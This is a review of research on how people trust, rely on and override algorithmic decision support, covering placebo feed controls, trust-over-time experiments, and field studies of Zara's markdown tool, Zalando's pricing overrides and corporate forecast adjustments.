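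In *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found that people felt they understood an algorithm merely because they believed they could look up how it works. This false sense of understanding could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason. A link labelled "How we calculate this score" might therefore increase reliance among caseworkers who never click on it.

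### Showing how a forecast is built

Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, measured accuracy as well as reliance. The analysis covered 230 people recruited on Mechanical Turk who worked in management or sales, or were students hoping to. Each reviewed a model's 14-day sales forecasts for three food products, based on real Walmart data, and could change the figure for any day.

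Some participants saw only the forecast, while others also saw a breakdown of it. For Memorial Day, for example, the model started from a general sales level of 72 units, subtracted 28.4 for the time of year and 16.5 because it was a Monday, and added 43.1 for the holiday, giving a forecast of about 70. A third version let people change parts of the breakdown, such as the effect of Mondays.

| | Forecast only | Breakdown | Adjustable breakdown |
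|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 75 | 77 | 78 |
| Share of forecasts that people changed | 86% | 78% | 62% |
| Total size of changes, compared with the model's total error | 38% | 25% | 32% |
| Error after changes (unchanged forecast = 1) | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| Satisfaction rating | 5.13 | 4.74 | 4.31 |

People who saw a breakdown left more forecasts unchanged. This was more appropriate reliance, since changes made the forecasts worse on average in every group, but it did not significantly improve accuracy.

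People who saw only the forecast were the most satisfied and rated their understanding of the model highest, although nobody had explained it to them. People with the adjustable breakdown rated their understanding lowest. Feddersen suggests that the more complex version made them realise how much they did not know. If so, a manager who chose between these designs based on those ratings would pick the one that gave users the least information.

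The adjustable breakdown was also the riskiest design. A change to the effect of Mondays alters every Monday in the forecast, so one poor judgement can cause many errors. Four of the five largest changes in the study came from the group with this design. On average, people improved forecasts only for products where a very simple forecasting method would have beaten the model. For example, participants raised one product's forecast that was visibly too low.

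The experiment encouraged unnecessary changes. Participants earned up to a dollar per product for improving on the model and lost nothing for making it worse, and they had no information that the model lacked. Feddersen describes this as a worst case. The groups may also have differed from the start. The version without explanations took less time and so paid more per hour, which may have attracted more experienced workers.

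### A slider that shuffles the feed

People may wrongly feel that they understand a system, as the participants who saw only a forecast probably did. They may also wrongly feel that they control it. In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) studied this through interviews and an online experiment with a social media feed. Some participants had a "popularity" slider that selected posts by how popular they were. Others had a placebo slider that looked the same but selected posts at random.

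People were more satisfied with the feed when they had a slider, whether or not the slider worked. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, put the placebo slider's effect in that experiment at about one point on a seven-point scale, which is large for a control that does nothing.

When the feed did not match their expectations, users often thought they were responsible. Others found ways to explain how the posts fitted the setting. Both reactions would weaken a feedback loop, because users who react in these ways have no reason to report that the setting is broken. An operator that counts complaints might find none and conclude that the setting works.

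Vaccaro and colleagues also looked at how people managed their own feeds outside the experiment. The controls on real platforms had little effect on satisfaction, and people often scrolled quickly past unwanted posts instead of using them. The placebo effect may therefore depend on a control being prominent or new.

### Four possible reasons for the effect

Hsu and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale to find out why a slider that didn't work might please people. They drew their sample from a panel of US households selected at random from a national address list, which made it more representative than the volunteers in most of these studies. The sample was still imperfect because only 14.5% of those invited completed the survey and the researchers removed many low-quality responses.

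The main analysis covered 762 people, who each browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Of these, 254 had a working popularity slider and 226 had a placebo slider. Another 150 had a button that only swapped the first two items in the feed. The remaining 132 had no setting, and half of them saw the feed in random order instead of by date. In the groups with a slider, the feed stayed in date order until someone used it.

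These groups allowed the researchers to test four mechanisms that make different predictions.

| Mechanism | Why a slider might please people | What should happen if this is right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectations | They expect it to improve the feed, and this colours what they see | People who use either slider feel more in control and so are more satisfied | Supported |
| Clicking | They have learned to associate clicking with getting what they want | Even the swap button makes people more satisfied | Not supported |
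| Sovereignty | They like being able to take control | People with a slider are more satisfied even if they don't use it | Not supported |
| Randomness | A shuffled feed is more varied | A shuffled feed is more satisfying without any slider | Not supported |

The effects were much smaller than in the original study. The largest difference in satisfaction was between people with the working slider and people with a shuffled feed and no slider. It was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, and the true difference was very probably below 0.45, so even the working slider did little for satisfaction.

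The average effects were small partly because only about 30% of the people with a slider used it. Among those who did, the placebo slider raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12% and had a similar effect on satisfaction. The working slider had about the same effect as the placebo.

The evidence for the expectations mechanism is indirect. Hsu and colleagues did not ask people what they expected, because asking can change expectations. Participants also chose whether to use the slider, and people who like to take charge may be more likely both to use it and to feel in control. The researchers adjusted for this and several other differences, but randomly assigning people to use the slider would have been more reliable.

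Hsu and colleagues also tried to find out why their effect was so much smaller. In follow-up experiments, they recruited regular Twitter users, had some people try several versions, and tested a slider with no explanation beyond the word "Popularity". The combined analysis covered 123 people who browsed their own feeds. Although over 60% of those with a slider used it, average satisfaction was about the same with the working slider as without any setting. People with a slider felt more in control even if they left it alone, but only those who used it were more satisfied. The researchers therefore consider the evidence on sovereignty from these experiments inconclusive.

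A difference in the feeds may explain the discrepancy. The original experiment showed 10 posts at a time, and people had to move the slider to see more, so even a slider that picked posts at random was useful. In the later experiments, people could see more posts by scrolling. If so, the slider in the original study was not a true placebo, and its one-point effect overstates how much a useless control can please people.

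### Whether choosing creates an illusion of control

Psychologists have long believed that choosing can create an illusion of control, in which people feel more likely to get a good result because they made the choice. The best-known evidence comes from a 1975 study by Ellen Langer, in which people were more reluctant to part with a lottery ticket they had chosen than with one they had been given. But they may just have liked the ticket they chose, or worried that they would regret giving it up if it won.

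Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) tested the idea directly in 17 experiments with 10,825 people. In the first nine, some participants chose their lottery numbers or chocolates, while others received them at random. Choosing made no detectable difference to how likely people thought they were to win, how much they bet, or how much they expected to enjoy the chocolate.

Two further experiments checked that these measures could detect a real advantage. In some versions, choosing was useful because people knew each number's chance of winning or could read each chocolate's flavour.

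| What people could choose | Measure | Chose | Did not choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers with equal chances | Average bet | 18 cents | 18 cents |
| Numbers with different chances | Average bet | 25 cents | 20 cents |
| Unlabelled chocolates | Expected satisfaction, out of 9 | 6.37 | 6.19 |
| Labelled chocolates | Expected satisfaction, out of 9 | 7.84 | 6.04 |

People responded to having a choice when it could get them something better. Otherwise, it made no significant difference.

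An apparent illusion did emerge when the researchers asked for exact probabilities. In one experiment, a prize was in one of three identical boxes. People who chose a box gave it, on average, a 35.6% chance of containing the prize, compared with 32.1% among people who received a box at random. Klusowski and colleagues argue that a few people already thought some boxes were luckier, and that choosing let them pick the one they favoured but did not create the belief.

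Suppose 10 people in 100 wrongly believe that the middle box has a 60% chance and each of the other two 20%, while everyone else believes the chances are equal. If people can choose, all 10 take the middle box, and the average estimate across the 100 people is 36%. If they receive boxes at random, the 10 get the middle box a third of the time, and the average is 33.3%. The choosers therefore appear more optimistic, even though choosing hasn't changed anyone's beliefs.

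Klusowski and colleagues tested this by looking at how likely each person thought their top-rated box was to win, whether or not they had that box. If choosing created an illusion, people who chose should have given higher estimates than people who didn't. They did not in any of the first four experiments where the researchers made this comparison. In two further experiments on the same point, some participants gave their estimates before they had a box. The researchers concluded overall that choosing reflects beliefs people already hold.

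These findings fit the expectations mechanism. The lottery players had no good reason to think that one box was better than another, and most didn't think so. A slider labelled "popularity" gives people a reason to expect a better feed, whether or not it works. So an organisation can't assume that every choice will raise trust. Letting nurses pick the colour of an alert probably won't make them think the alert is more accurate, but telling them that a new setting removes false alarms might, even if the setting is broken.

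### Why satisfied users are weak evidence that a setting works

If people like working and broken settings almost equally, their satisfaction is weak evidence of which kind they have. Suppose a hospital thinks a new setting has a 50% chance of working, and that 60% of nurses would be satisfied with a working version and 55% with a broken one. Hearing that one nurse is satisfied should raise the hospital's estimate to only 52%. Surveying more nurses would help only if the hospital knew how many would be satisfied with a broken version, which hospitals almost never know.

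The feed experiments don't show how strong the effect would be in a hospital. They measured satisfaction rather than trust in advice about a patient. People browsed for entertainment, had nothing to lose and could not check whether a post belonged in the feed. A nurse who raises an alert threshold can notice whether alerts become less frequent, and so might quickly discover that the setting is broken. But even a busy ward has quiet days by chance, and a nurse who expects fewer alerts may take one as proof that the setting works. Kocielnik and colleagues' email assistant, whose slider was also effectively a placebo, is closer to decision support, but their experiment provided only weak evidence that such a slider makes people accept a system.

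Placebo controls are also a risky way to gain trust. Hsu and colleagues warn that users' expectations can deteriorate quickly, and that people who no longer believe in settings may benefit less from ones that work. They cite Facebook's "Friends Only" setting, which appeared to restrict who received a person's data but still let apps used by that person's friends collect it. A lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed.

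They suggest that auditors ask people how they think a setting works and why they use it. If the answers don't match what the software does, there is a problem. In a hospital, the questions might show that nurses believe a threshold applies to every patient when it applies only to new admissions. This would be more useful than a satisfaction score because it identifies a problem the hospital can correct.

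The most direct check, which doesn't rely on users' opinions, is for staff to run the software on last month's records with the alert threshold at 20% and then at 30%, and confirm that the second run drops exactly the alerts with scores below 30%. They can repeat the test after each software update, since an update might disconnect a setting without changing how it looks on the screen. Passing the test would show that the setting works as labeled, but not that the higher threshold is better for patients.

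## Studies of trust over repeated use

To sustain trust, a control has to affect how trust changes over many decisions, not just its level on one day. Suppose nurses who can adjust an alert threshold rate their trust at 6.5 out of 10 in the first week and 5.5 after three months, while nurses who can't adjust it go from 5.5 to 5.0. In a survey at three months, the nurses with the control would report higher trust, even though they had lost twice as much. To find out whether control slows the loss, researchers need repeated ratings from people with and without it. Most studies of trust over time collect repeated ratings but don't compare these two groups.

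### Operators who could switch to manual control

The best-known experiments used a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could run it by hand or leave parts of it to three automatic controllers, and they rated their trust in the automation as they went along. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments with this plant. In the first, both brief and continuous faults affected trust over several trials.

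Lee and See later cited the equation from the second experiment as evidence that trust lags behind events. Besides trust, the equation included operators' confidence in their own manual control and each operator's bias for or against automation. In the third experiment, these biases matched the operators' general attitudes to automation.

Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, found that operators were much more willing to leave automatic control than to return to it. Operators took over by hand when faults made automatic control impossible, but when disturbances affected manual control, very few switched to automatic, even when staying with manual control led to a catastrophic failure. The option to switch therefore protected the plant better against faulty automation than against problems with manual control. A buyer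 who is used to overriding a forecast might similarly keep overriding it after the model's forecasts have become better than their own.

Distrust also had a benefit. In Lee's fourth experiment, operators checked automation more often when they didn't trust it.

All the operators could switch, so these experiments can't show whether being able to do so slowed the loss of trust.

### How one fault affects later trust

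Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report, set out the equation that best fitted the operators' trust ratings. With the coefficients multiplied out, it is

trust now = 0.570 × last trust − 0.740 × fault now + 0.296 × last fault + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × last performance

Trust ranges from 1 to 10 and performance from 0 to 100. Fault sizes 1 to 4 mean that the plant departed from the operator's setting by an average of 15%, 20%, 30% and 35%, respectively. The first term means that 57% of any rise or fall in trust carries over to the next trial. The "last fault" term is positive because last trial's trust already includes the damage from that trial's fault, and this term cancels some of it.

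The table shows what the equation implies for the largest fault if performance stays the same.

| Trial | Change in trust if the fault lasts one trial | Change in trust if the fault continues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.96 | −2.96 |
| 2 | −0.50 | −3.46 |
| 3 | −0.29 | −3.75 |
| 4 | −0.16 | −3.91 |
| Eventually | 0 | −4.13 |

In practice, a fault would usually reduce performance as well, so trust would fall further. A lasting 10-point drop in performance lowers trust by 0.62 points immediately and by 1.14 points eventually.

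According to this equation, trust settles at a level that depends on the faults and the plant's performance, rather than declining with time, and it recovers if someone repairs the fault. A control could sustain trust by leading to repairs, which is feedback for action. It could also make people react less to each fault, which would reduce the equation's fault coefficient below 0.740. A weaker reaction would be welcome if people overreact to faults, but dangerous if the system is getting worse. Researchers could distinguish the two effects by fitting the equation separately to people with and without a control.

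The exact numbers probably don't apply outside the simulator. The operators were novices, and the equation treats the step from a 15% fault to a 20% fault as equal to the step from 20% to 30%. It includes data from only one trial back because adding earlier trials did not improve the fit, but a doctor may remember one dangerous recommendation for years.

Trust also doesn't always recover when a system improves. Dalhousie University's *most people dont trust automation and it gets worse* describes a study in which an automated system's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials, but users' trust in it kept falling. This seems to conflict with Berger and colleagues' call-centre experiment, where people relied on software more after watching it improve. However, that software started with an error of only 12%, and participants saw the true figure after every forecast. When a system is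 wrong half the time at first, later successes may not correct users' first impression. If so, an operator who releases a poor model and plans to improve it from user feedback may lose the users before the model improves.

### Feedback that arrives the next day

Unlike the plant operators, who could see the effects of a fault quickly, users of decision support often have to wait for results. Fer, Lafond and colleagues (2025), in *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations*, studied this situation with 53 volunteers, who looked for soldiers in photographs. In each of five sessions, participants classified 30 images. For each image, they made a first decision, saw an AI recommendation for five seconds, and made a final decision. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 at the start of each session and after every 10 images.

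Participants received feedback the day after each session. All three groups saw a ranking of participants. One group also learned its own score, the AI's score and the score of the final decisions. Another also saw six of the previous day's images with the right answers and the AI's estimated probabilities. The third saw only the ranking.

Fer and colleagues then trained several kinds of statistical model to predict the trust ratings, leaving out the first session, in which ratings varied widely. The best model was a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. It accounted for 64.9% of the variance in trust. Adding running totals of past results, such as how often the AI had disagreed with the participant, raised this to 70.4%. The tree's typical error was 0.65 points.

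The researchers also removed one input at a time from a version that accounted for 69.9% of the variance.

| Input removed | Variance accounted for without it |
|---|---|
| Trust at the very start | 52.0% |
| The participant's identity | 60.7% |
| Type of feedback | 67.8% |
| Running total of disagreements with the AI | 69.2% |
| Running total of the gap between the AI's errors and the participant's | 70.4% |

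People's views before they saw any recommendations predicted their later trust far better than the feedback they received. Lee similarly found that individual biases reflected general attitudes to automation. A hospital that compares trust on two wards may therefore be comparing the staff's existing attitudes, and it needs a rating from before the system arrived to check.

The result does not rule out an effect of feedback. A participant's identity often indicated the type of feedback, so removing either input from the tree understates that input's importance. Identity was useful probably because the tree had been trained on other ratings from the same people, and its predictions would be less accurate for new users. Fer and colleagues also predicted individual ratings without reporting whether average trust rose or fell, and participants could not change the AI. The abstract describes a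 study over several weeks, but five sessions two days apart take less than two weeks.

### When trust falls further than reliance

A fall in trust matters to an operator mainly if it changes what people do. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies to see whether reliance changes with trust after a system fails. Most measured people's stated trust or their intention to use the system. Only one, by Klingbeil and colleagues, deliberately introduced AI errors. Its participants' trust fell somewhat after the errors, but their reliance fell less, and they still relied on the AI too much.

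In a second study, describing a decision as risky changed people's stated trust more than their reliance. None of the six studies formally tested whether reliance changed with the system's accuracy over time. The review's conclusion that lower trust doesn't consistently reduce reliance therefore rests on very little evidence. It also can't be a general rule, because Berger and colleagues' participants relied on software much less after they saw it make mistakes without improving.

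People can rely on a system for reasons other than trust, so a fall in trust on a staff survey doesn't necessarily mean that staff have become more careful. Fike and colleagues recommend studies with repeated interactions, and evaluations that measure whether people's decisions to rely on a system follow its performance.

### A system that responds to the user's trust

The reverse approach is to let the system adjust to the user. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this with doctors diagnosing invented patients and laypeople answering school science questions. Each participant worked through 30 problems. On each, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

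The researchers looked at cases in which the doctor's first answer differed from the AI's. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Trust worked rather like an alert threshold, since raising or lowering it reduced one kind of error and increased the other. But the doctors were not randomly assigned to high or low trust, and those who knew less may have both trusted the AI more and made more mistakes.

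Srinivasan and Thomason then had the AI display reasons for its answer when a participant's trust was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. The first reduced under-reliance on the AI and the second reduced over-reliance, among both doctors and laypeople. Each group had only 20 doctors, so the size of the benefit for doctors is uncertain.

The approach also worked when a real language model replaced the simulated AI. The table gives the results for laypeople answering science questions, with 30 people in each group.

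| Measure | No change in display | Display matched to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Right final answers when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Showing supporting reasons every time worked less well and made the doctors' final answers less accurate. The researchers suspect that people saw too many misleading explanations and stopped believing them. This may help explain why experiments that show everyone the same explanation throughout often find little benefit.

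Among laypeople, a compulsory 10-second pause reduced acceptance of wrong advice when trust was high. When trust was low, the researchers tried a message that the AI was "thinking", although it was doing no extra work. The message did not reduce how often people rejected correct advice.

A hospital would find the method hard to copy because the AI needed a new trust rating after every case. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of inferring trust from past decisions and results instead, but none reliably detected when trust was low or high. Participants also learned the right answer immediately, which rarely happens on a ward. The simulated AI was right in 71% of cases, while the doctors were right in 74% without it, so there was good reason to make trusting doctors reconsider. But high trust can be appropriate, and if a system were much more accurate than its users, making them doubt its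 answers could do harm. The researchers make a similar point. They also recommend telling users that the system is tracking their trust.

Their aim was better decisions, not lasting trust. If the method works, people's trust can rise and fall without doing as much damage.

### Choosing the kind of help

A Harvard project adapted its advice to each user but did not measure trust. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two sets of exercises better suited a fictitious person. For each question, the software could give no help, give only an explanation, give a recommendation with an explanation, or show a button that revealed the recommendation.

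The researchers first gave 142 people different kinds of help at random. They then used reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions lead to the best results, to find which kind worked best in which situation. The software took into account what the question tested, how well the person had done so far, and the person's "need for cognition", meaning how much they like effortful thinking.

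The researchers tested the resulting rules in two experiments, with 316 and 964 people. People whose help was chosen to maximise accuracy made significantly more correct decisions than those with any other type of support. In many cases, according to Harvard's engineering school, people and AI together did better than either alone. Rules designed to help people learn the task were less successful, beating the accuracy rules on learning only in the first experiment, and only among people with a low need for cognition.

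The gain in accuracy is probably larger than a real system could achieve. The researchers gave the software information about whether the AI's recommendation was right, as a stand-in for the AI's uncertainty, so the software could learn to withhold wrong recommendations. They admit this is unrealistic. A hospital's software would have only an estimate of its own uncertainty.

The button was the users' only control, and people with a low need for cognition seldom pressed it. Most people who had a slider in Hsu and colleagues' main experiment also left it alone. A control that users must choose to use may do little for those least inclined to question the system, unless someone else uses it for them.

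### Does control slow the loss of trust?

One small experiment varied people's control over a robot and measured their trust more than once. In *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (2025), 27 people assembled gearboxes with a robot. Eleven could set the robot's speed with buttons, six had a robot that adjusted its speed to how close they were to it, and ten had a robot with a fixed speed. Trust rose from start to end across the whole sample, and the three groups ended with similar levels of trust.

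People with the buttons felt more autonomous than those with the fixed robot but also found the task more demanding. With 11 people in one group and 10 in the other, the experiment was too small to have a good chance of detecting an effect of control on trust unless that effect was larger than a standard deviation. Because trust rose, the experiment also can't show whether control slows a decline in trust.

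The table compares the designs.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What users could change | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Moray | Faults and disturbances | Everyone could switch between manual and automatic | A series of simulator trials |
| Fer and colleagues | Type of feedback | Nothing | Five sessions, two days apart |
| Srinivasan and Thomason | Explanations and pauses | Nothing | One session of 30 problems |
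| Buçinca and colleagues | Kind of help | Whether to see the advice, on some questions | One online session |
| *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* | Who set the robot's speed | The speed, in one group | About an hour |

Dietvorst and colleagues' test of continued use lasted for only 10 more forecasts. A search found no studies that followed users of an adjustable decision-support system for months and measured their trust repeatedly. Research on user-adjustable automation is scarce in general. The gearbox paper cites a 2022 review by Calhoun that found ten times as many studies of automation that adjusts itself as of automation that people adjust.

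Some longer studies tracked workers' trust in a system without testing whether being able to adjust it affected that trust. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) cites a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics experts came to trust an AI system over time, although they recognised its imperfections. Records from seven sales campaigns at the clothing retailer Zara show what managers did, but not how much they trusted the system.

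A long study would also have to account for changes in its users. *Open Questions* asks what happens to professionals' own judgement after months of using a capable AI. If it declines, they will correct the system's errors less accurately, and letting them adjust the system might improve accuracy in the first month but reduce it in the twelfth. People who lose trust may also stop answering surveys. If half of 100 users rate their trust at 6 and half at 3, the average is 4.5. If 20 of those who gave a 3 stop answering, the average rises to about 4.9, though nobody's rating has changed.

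An operator could run the missing test by giving a new setting to a random half of its wards or shops, keeping the underlying model the same in both halves, and asking about trust every month, starting before the change. The questionnaire would have to be short. *Missing Pieces* (2024), in which gig drivers used an AI decision aid on 7 days within a fortnight, included only a few items from each trust questionnaire because the researchers thought repeating them in full was infeasible. The operator would also need to record how often the system was wrong and what users did about it, to check whether their trust was deserved.

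## Field studies in companies

Companies often keep records of what their software recommended and what staff did instead, sometimes for years. The records rarely include trust ratings, but they cover real decisions with money at stake. Some companies have also experimented by changing what staff see or blocking their overrides.

### Zara's markdown tool

The clothing retailer Zara holds a clearance sale of about 10 to 12 weeks at the end of each season. One manager per country sets the prices and usually changes them every week. A price can't go back up during the sale, and products that reach the same price must share it until the end, so an early mistake is hard to undo.

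Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, describe the rule of thumb that managers used before they had software to help. Managers divided the remaining stock by the current rate of sales to estimate when a product would run out, and cut the price if that date fell after the end of the sale. They also cut prices to merge products into fewer price categories, which left fewer prices to set. Most aimed to sell at least 90% of the stock.

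Selling everything doesn't always bring in the most money. Suppose a manager could sell 400 of 600 shirts at €20, or all 600 at €12. The higher price earns €8,000 instead of €7,200, but it leaves 200 unsold shirts in the shop for everyone to see.

Zara's decision-support system forecasts demand and recommends the prices that should earn the most over the whole clearance sale. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, it raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara gradually introduced it elsewhere, but by 2010 it was clear that managers often ignored it. In countries where Zara owns the shops, managers at its Spanish headquarters had to use the tool but could override any price. In franchise countries, partner companies set the prices and could use the tool as they liked. Managers' bonuses depended on revenue, so Zara had expected them to follow the recommendations without being told to.

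The table shows what they did in the winter 2010 sale.

| Manager's decision | Own stores (34 countries) | Franchises (22 countries) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |

The overrides fit the old rule. For each extra week a product would take to sell out, managers were about one percentage point more likely to override the advice in both kinds of country, and their overrides were larger. Managers who didn't follow the advice also merged more price categories than the software recommended.

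Having more prices to set had opposite effects on the two groups. Each additional category in a product group made own-store managers 2.6 points more likely to override the software but franchise managers 1.5 points less likely, though the franchise result is statistically weaker. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that both groups were simplifying a heavy workload, own-store managers by using their old rule and franchise managers by letting the software decide.

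Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca treat the recommended prices as the best ones. The pilot supports this on average, but a manager who cut a price because a competitor had opened next door may have been right.

### Two changes to the screen

The tool's screen copied the old weekly reports, so it prominently displayed stock and sales speed. In summer 2011 Zara added a revenue score for each product group, so managers could see a measure of what they were supposed to maximise. The score was the clearance revenue so far, divided by what the initial stock would have earned at full price. In summer 2012 Zara added a reference point, the manager's own score for the same product group in the same week of the previous year.

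Zara made both changes everywhere at once, so no untreated group exists for comparison. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Own-store managers had given feedback on the screen and helped design the changes, while franchise managers had not. The researchers therefore counted franchises as the group that received the changes and own stores as the control group.

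The revenue score alone had no significant effect on how often franchises followed the advice. After Zara added the previous year's score, franchise adherence, which started at 46.4%, rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to Zara's own stores. In the simplest version of the analysis, which controlled for managers' experience with the tool and the number of shops, adherence rose by about 8 points in franchises and fell by about 1.5 points in own stores.

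This estimate is reliable only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. Franchises started lower and had more room to improve, so they might have caught up anyway. But they did not catch up after Zara added the revenue score alone, which makes gradual learning a less likely explanation. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca also cite this to reject the idea that any change to the screen would have reminded franchises to use the tool. A delayed response to the revenue score is harder to rule out. Own-store managers also saw the new screen. If it made them follow the advice more often, the true effect on franchises was larger than 9.5 points. The researchers call these results preliminary.

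Adherence changed most among the franchise managers who had followed the advice least. It rose by 15.3 points in the lowest quarter of managers and 5.5 points in the next, did not change in the third, and fell by 4.7 points in the highest. Part of this pattern is probably chance, since extreme figures tend to move toward the average when measured again.

In winter 2013, more than a year after the change, franchises were still following the advice about as often as Zara's own stores. The managers who had helped design the screen showed no comparable gain, which is some evidence against the idea that having a say in the system is what wins people over. However, those managers had started from a higher level, and Zara did not choose them at random.

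Revenue scores were also higher in winter 2013 than in winter 2010. IESE's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023), an account from the business school where Sáez de Tejada Cuenca works, reports that managers who overrode the tool more often earned less. Neither fact proves that following the advice raised revenue. Managers override more when products sell slowly, and slow-selling products earn less whoever sets the price. The 2008 pilot is better evidence that the tool makes money.

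### When overrides lose money

A company can measure the value of overrides more directly by allowing them in some cases and not in others. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, report such an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer let its merchants override a data-driven tool in case they had information the tool lacked. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

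Within that average, overrides increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing and reduced it for mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that the software has little sales history to learn from when a part is new, while a merchant may already know which cars need it. For a part that has sold for ten years, the records probably contain most of what the merchant knows. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at another large retailer, similarly reports that managers improved forecasts when historical data were limited or conditions were uncertain, but made them worse when they were under pressure from others or had incentives that conflicted with accuracy.

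*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two larger experiments run by the online fashion retailer Zalando. Three of the four researchers worked for the company. An algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country, and category managers can replace it with a larger one. These managers know the fashion market well, but they set the same discount in every country, whereas the algorithm can vary it.

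Before the experiments, the researchers ranked the managers' overrides using a simple prediction of the difference in profit margin between the algorithm's price and the manager's. In the first experiment, they blocked a random selection of overrides from the half that ranked worst. In the second, they blocked overrides regardless of quality. The managers did not know about the first experiment, so they could not change their behaviour in response.

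| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides that the researchers could block | The half with the worst predictions | All |
| Scale | About 33,000 products in 12 countries | About 650,000 products in 8 countries |
| Length | 15 days | 13 days |
| Effect of blocking on price | +30% | +14% |
| Effect on units sold | −65% | −39% |
| Effect on revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Effect on profit | +237% | No significant change |

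The figures for the second experiment cover the products that managers had tried to reprice, about 7% of the total. The 237% rise in profit probably reflects a low starting point, since some groups of these products would have lost money at the managers' prices. Two weeks is also a short time to judge a clearance price, because unsold clothes may need deeper discounts later.

In the second experiment, the overall result combined good and bad overrides. Blocking the half of overrides with better predictions reduced profit. Blocking the other half seemed to increase it, but that could be due to chance. A rule that accepted all overrides or rejected them all would therefore have given up some profit.

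The prediction came from the company's existing forecasts, which did not include what the managers knew about new trends, but it was still good enough to help separate useful overrides from harmful ones in advance. A retailer could use such a prediction to block the worst overrides, as Huelden and colleagues propose, or to ask the manager for a reason before accepting them. The second option would still let managers correct the algorithm when its forecast is wrong.

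### Large and small changes to forecasts

In Fildes and Goodwin's 2007 survey, which they cite in *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems*, company forecasters reported changing an average of 67% of their software's statistical forecasts, either by adjusting them or by averaging them with a personal judgement. Only 44% said they checked whether their changes had improved accuracy.

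Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Effective forecasting for supply-chain planning*, checked more than 12,000 forecasts from four companies against the sales that followed. They published the results in 2009 as *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often helped little or reduced it. About a third of the adjustments changed the forecast by less than 10%, too little to suggest that the forecaster had important new information. Increases were much less likely than decreases to improve the forecast and were more often in the wrong direction, which Fildes and colleagues attribute to optimism.

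One of the four was a pharmaceutical company, and Fildes and Goodwin later analysed its forecasts from 2003 and 2004 in more detail. The table shows how adjustments made at its monthly review meetings changed the average error.

| Size of the adjustment | Increases | Decreases |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Error 10.6% larger | Error 3.4% smaller |
| 10% to 50% | Error 2.8% larger | Error 25.1% smaller |
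| 50% to 100% | Error 9.9% larger | Error 69.5% smaller |

The article's text gives 26.3% instead of 9.9% for the largest increases shown here, but either figure means that these adjustments raised the error. Upward and downward adjustments together reduced the error by 5.2%. That would have reassured a manager who saw only the overall figure, but the company could have reduced the error further by rejecting every increase.

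In some of the laboratory experiments, a tight limit on adjustments kept people from doing much damage, but at this company a 10% limit would have prevented the most valuable changes. The forecasters probably made large cuts mainly when they had solid information, such as the loss of a contract, so the quality of their adjustments rose with size. Given their record, asking for evidence before any increase would have worked better than limiting every change.

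Some increases may not have been meant to make the forecast more accurate. Fildes and Goodwin note that an operations department may inflate a forecast to avoid running out of stock, while sales staff may prefer a low forecast they can beat. An analyst who finds a bias therefore needs to ask what the forecaster gains from it before offering statistical training.

### A company that kept adjusting for years

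The pharmaceutical company, a British subsidiary of an American firm, is also a rare case of researchers returning to study adjustable software after a long gap. Fildes and Goodwin visited it in 2004 and again 14 years later. They interviewed managers, watched forecasting meetings and compared forecasts with sales.

The subsidiary had bought its forecasting system seven years before the first visit. Middle managers chose it over two alternatives by nine votes to one, mainly because it was easy to use. Marketing and sales staff particularly liked how easily they could change the forecasts. By 2004 the subsidiary had lost the manual. Most users were satisfied, and nobody suggested replacing the system.

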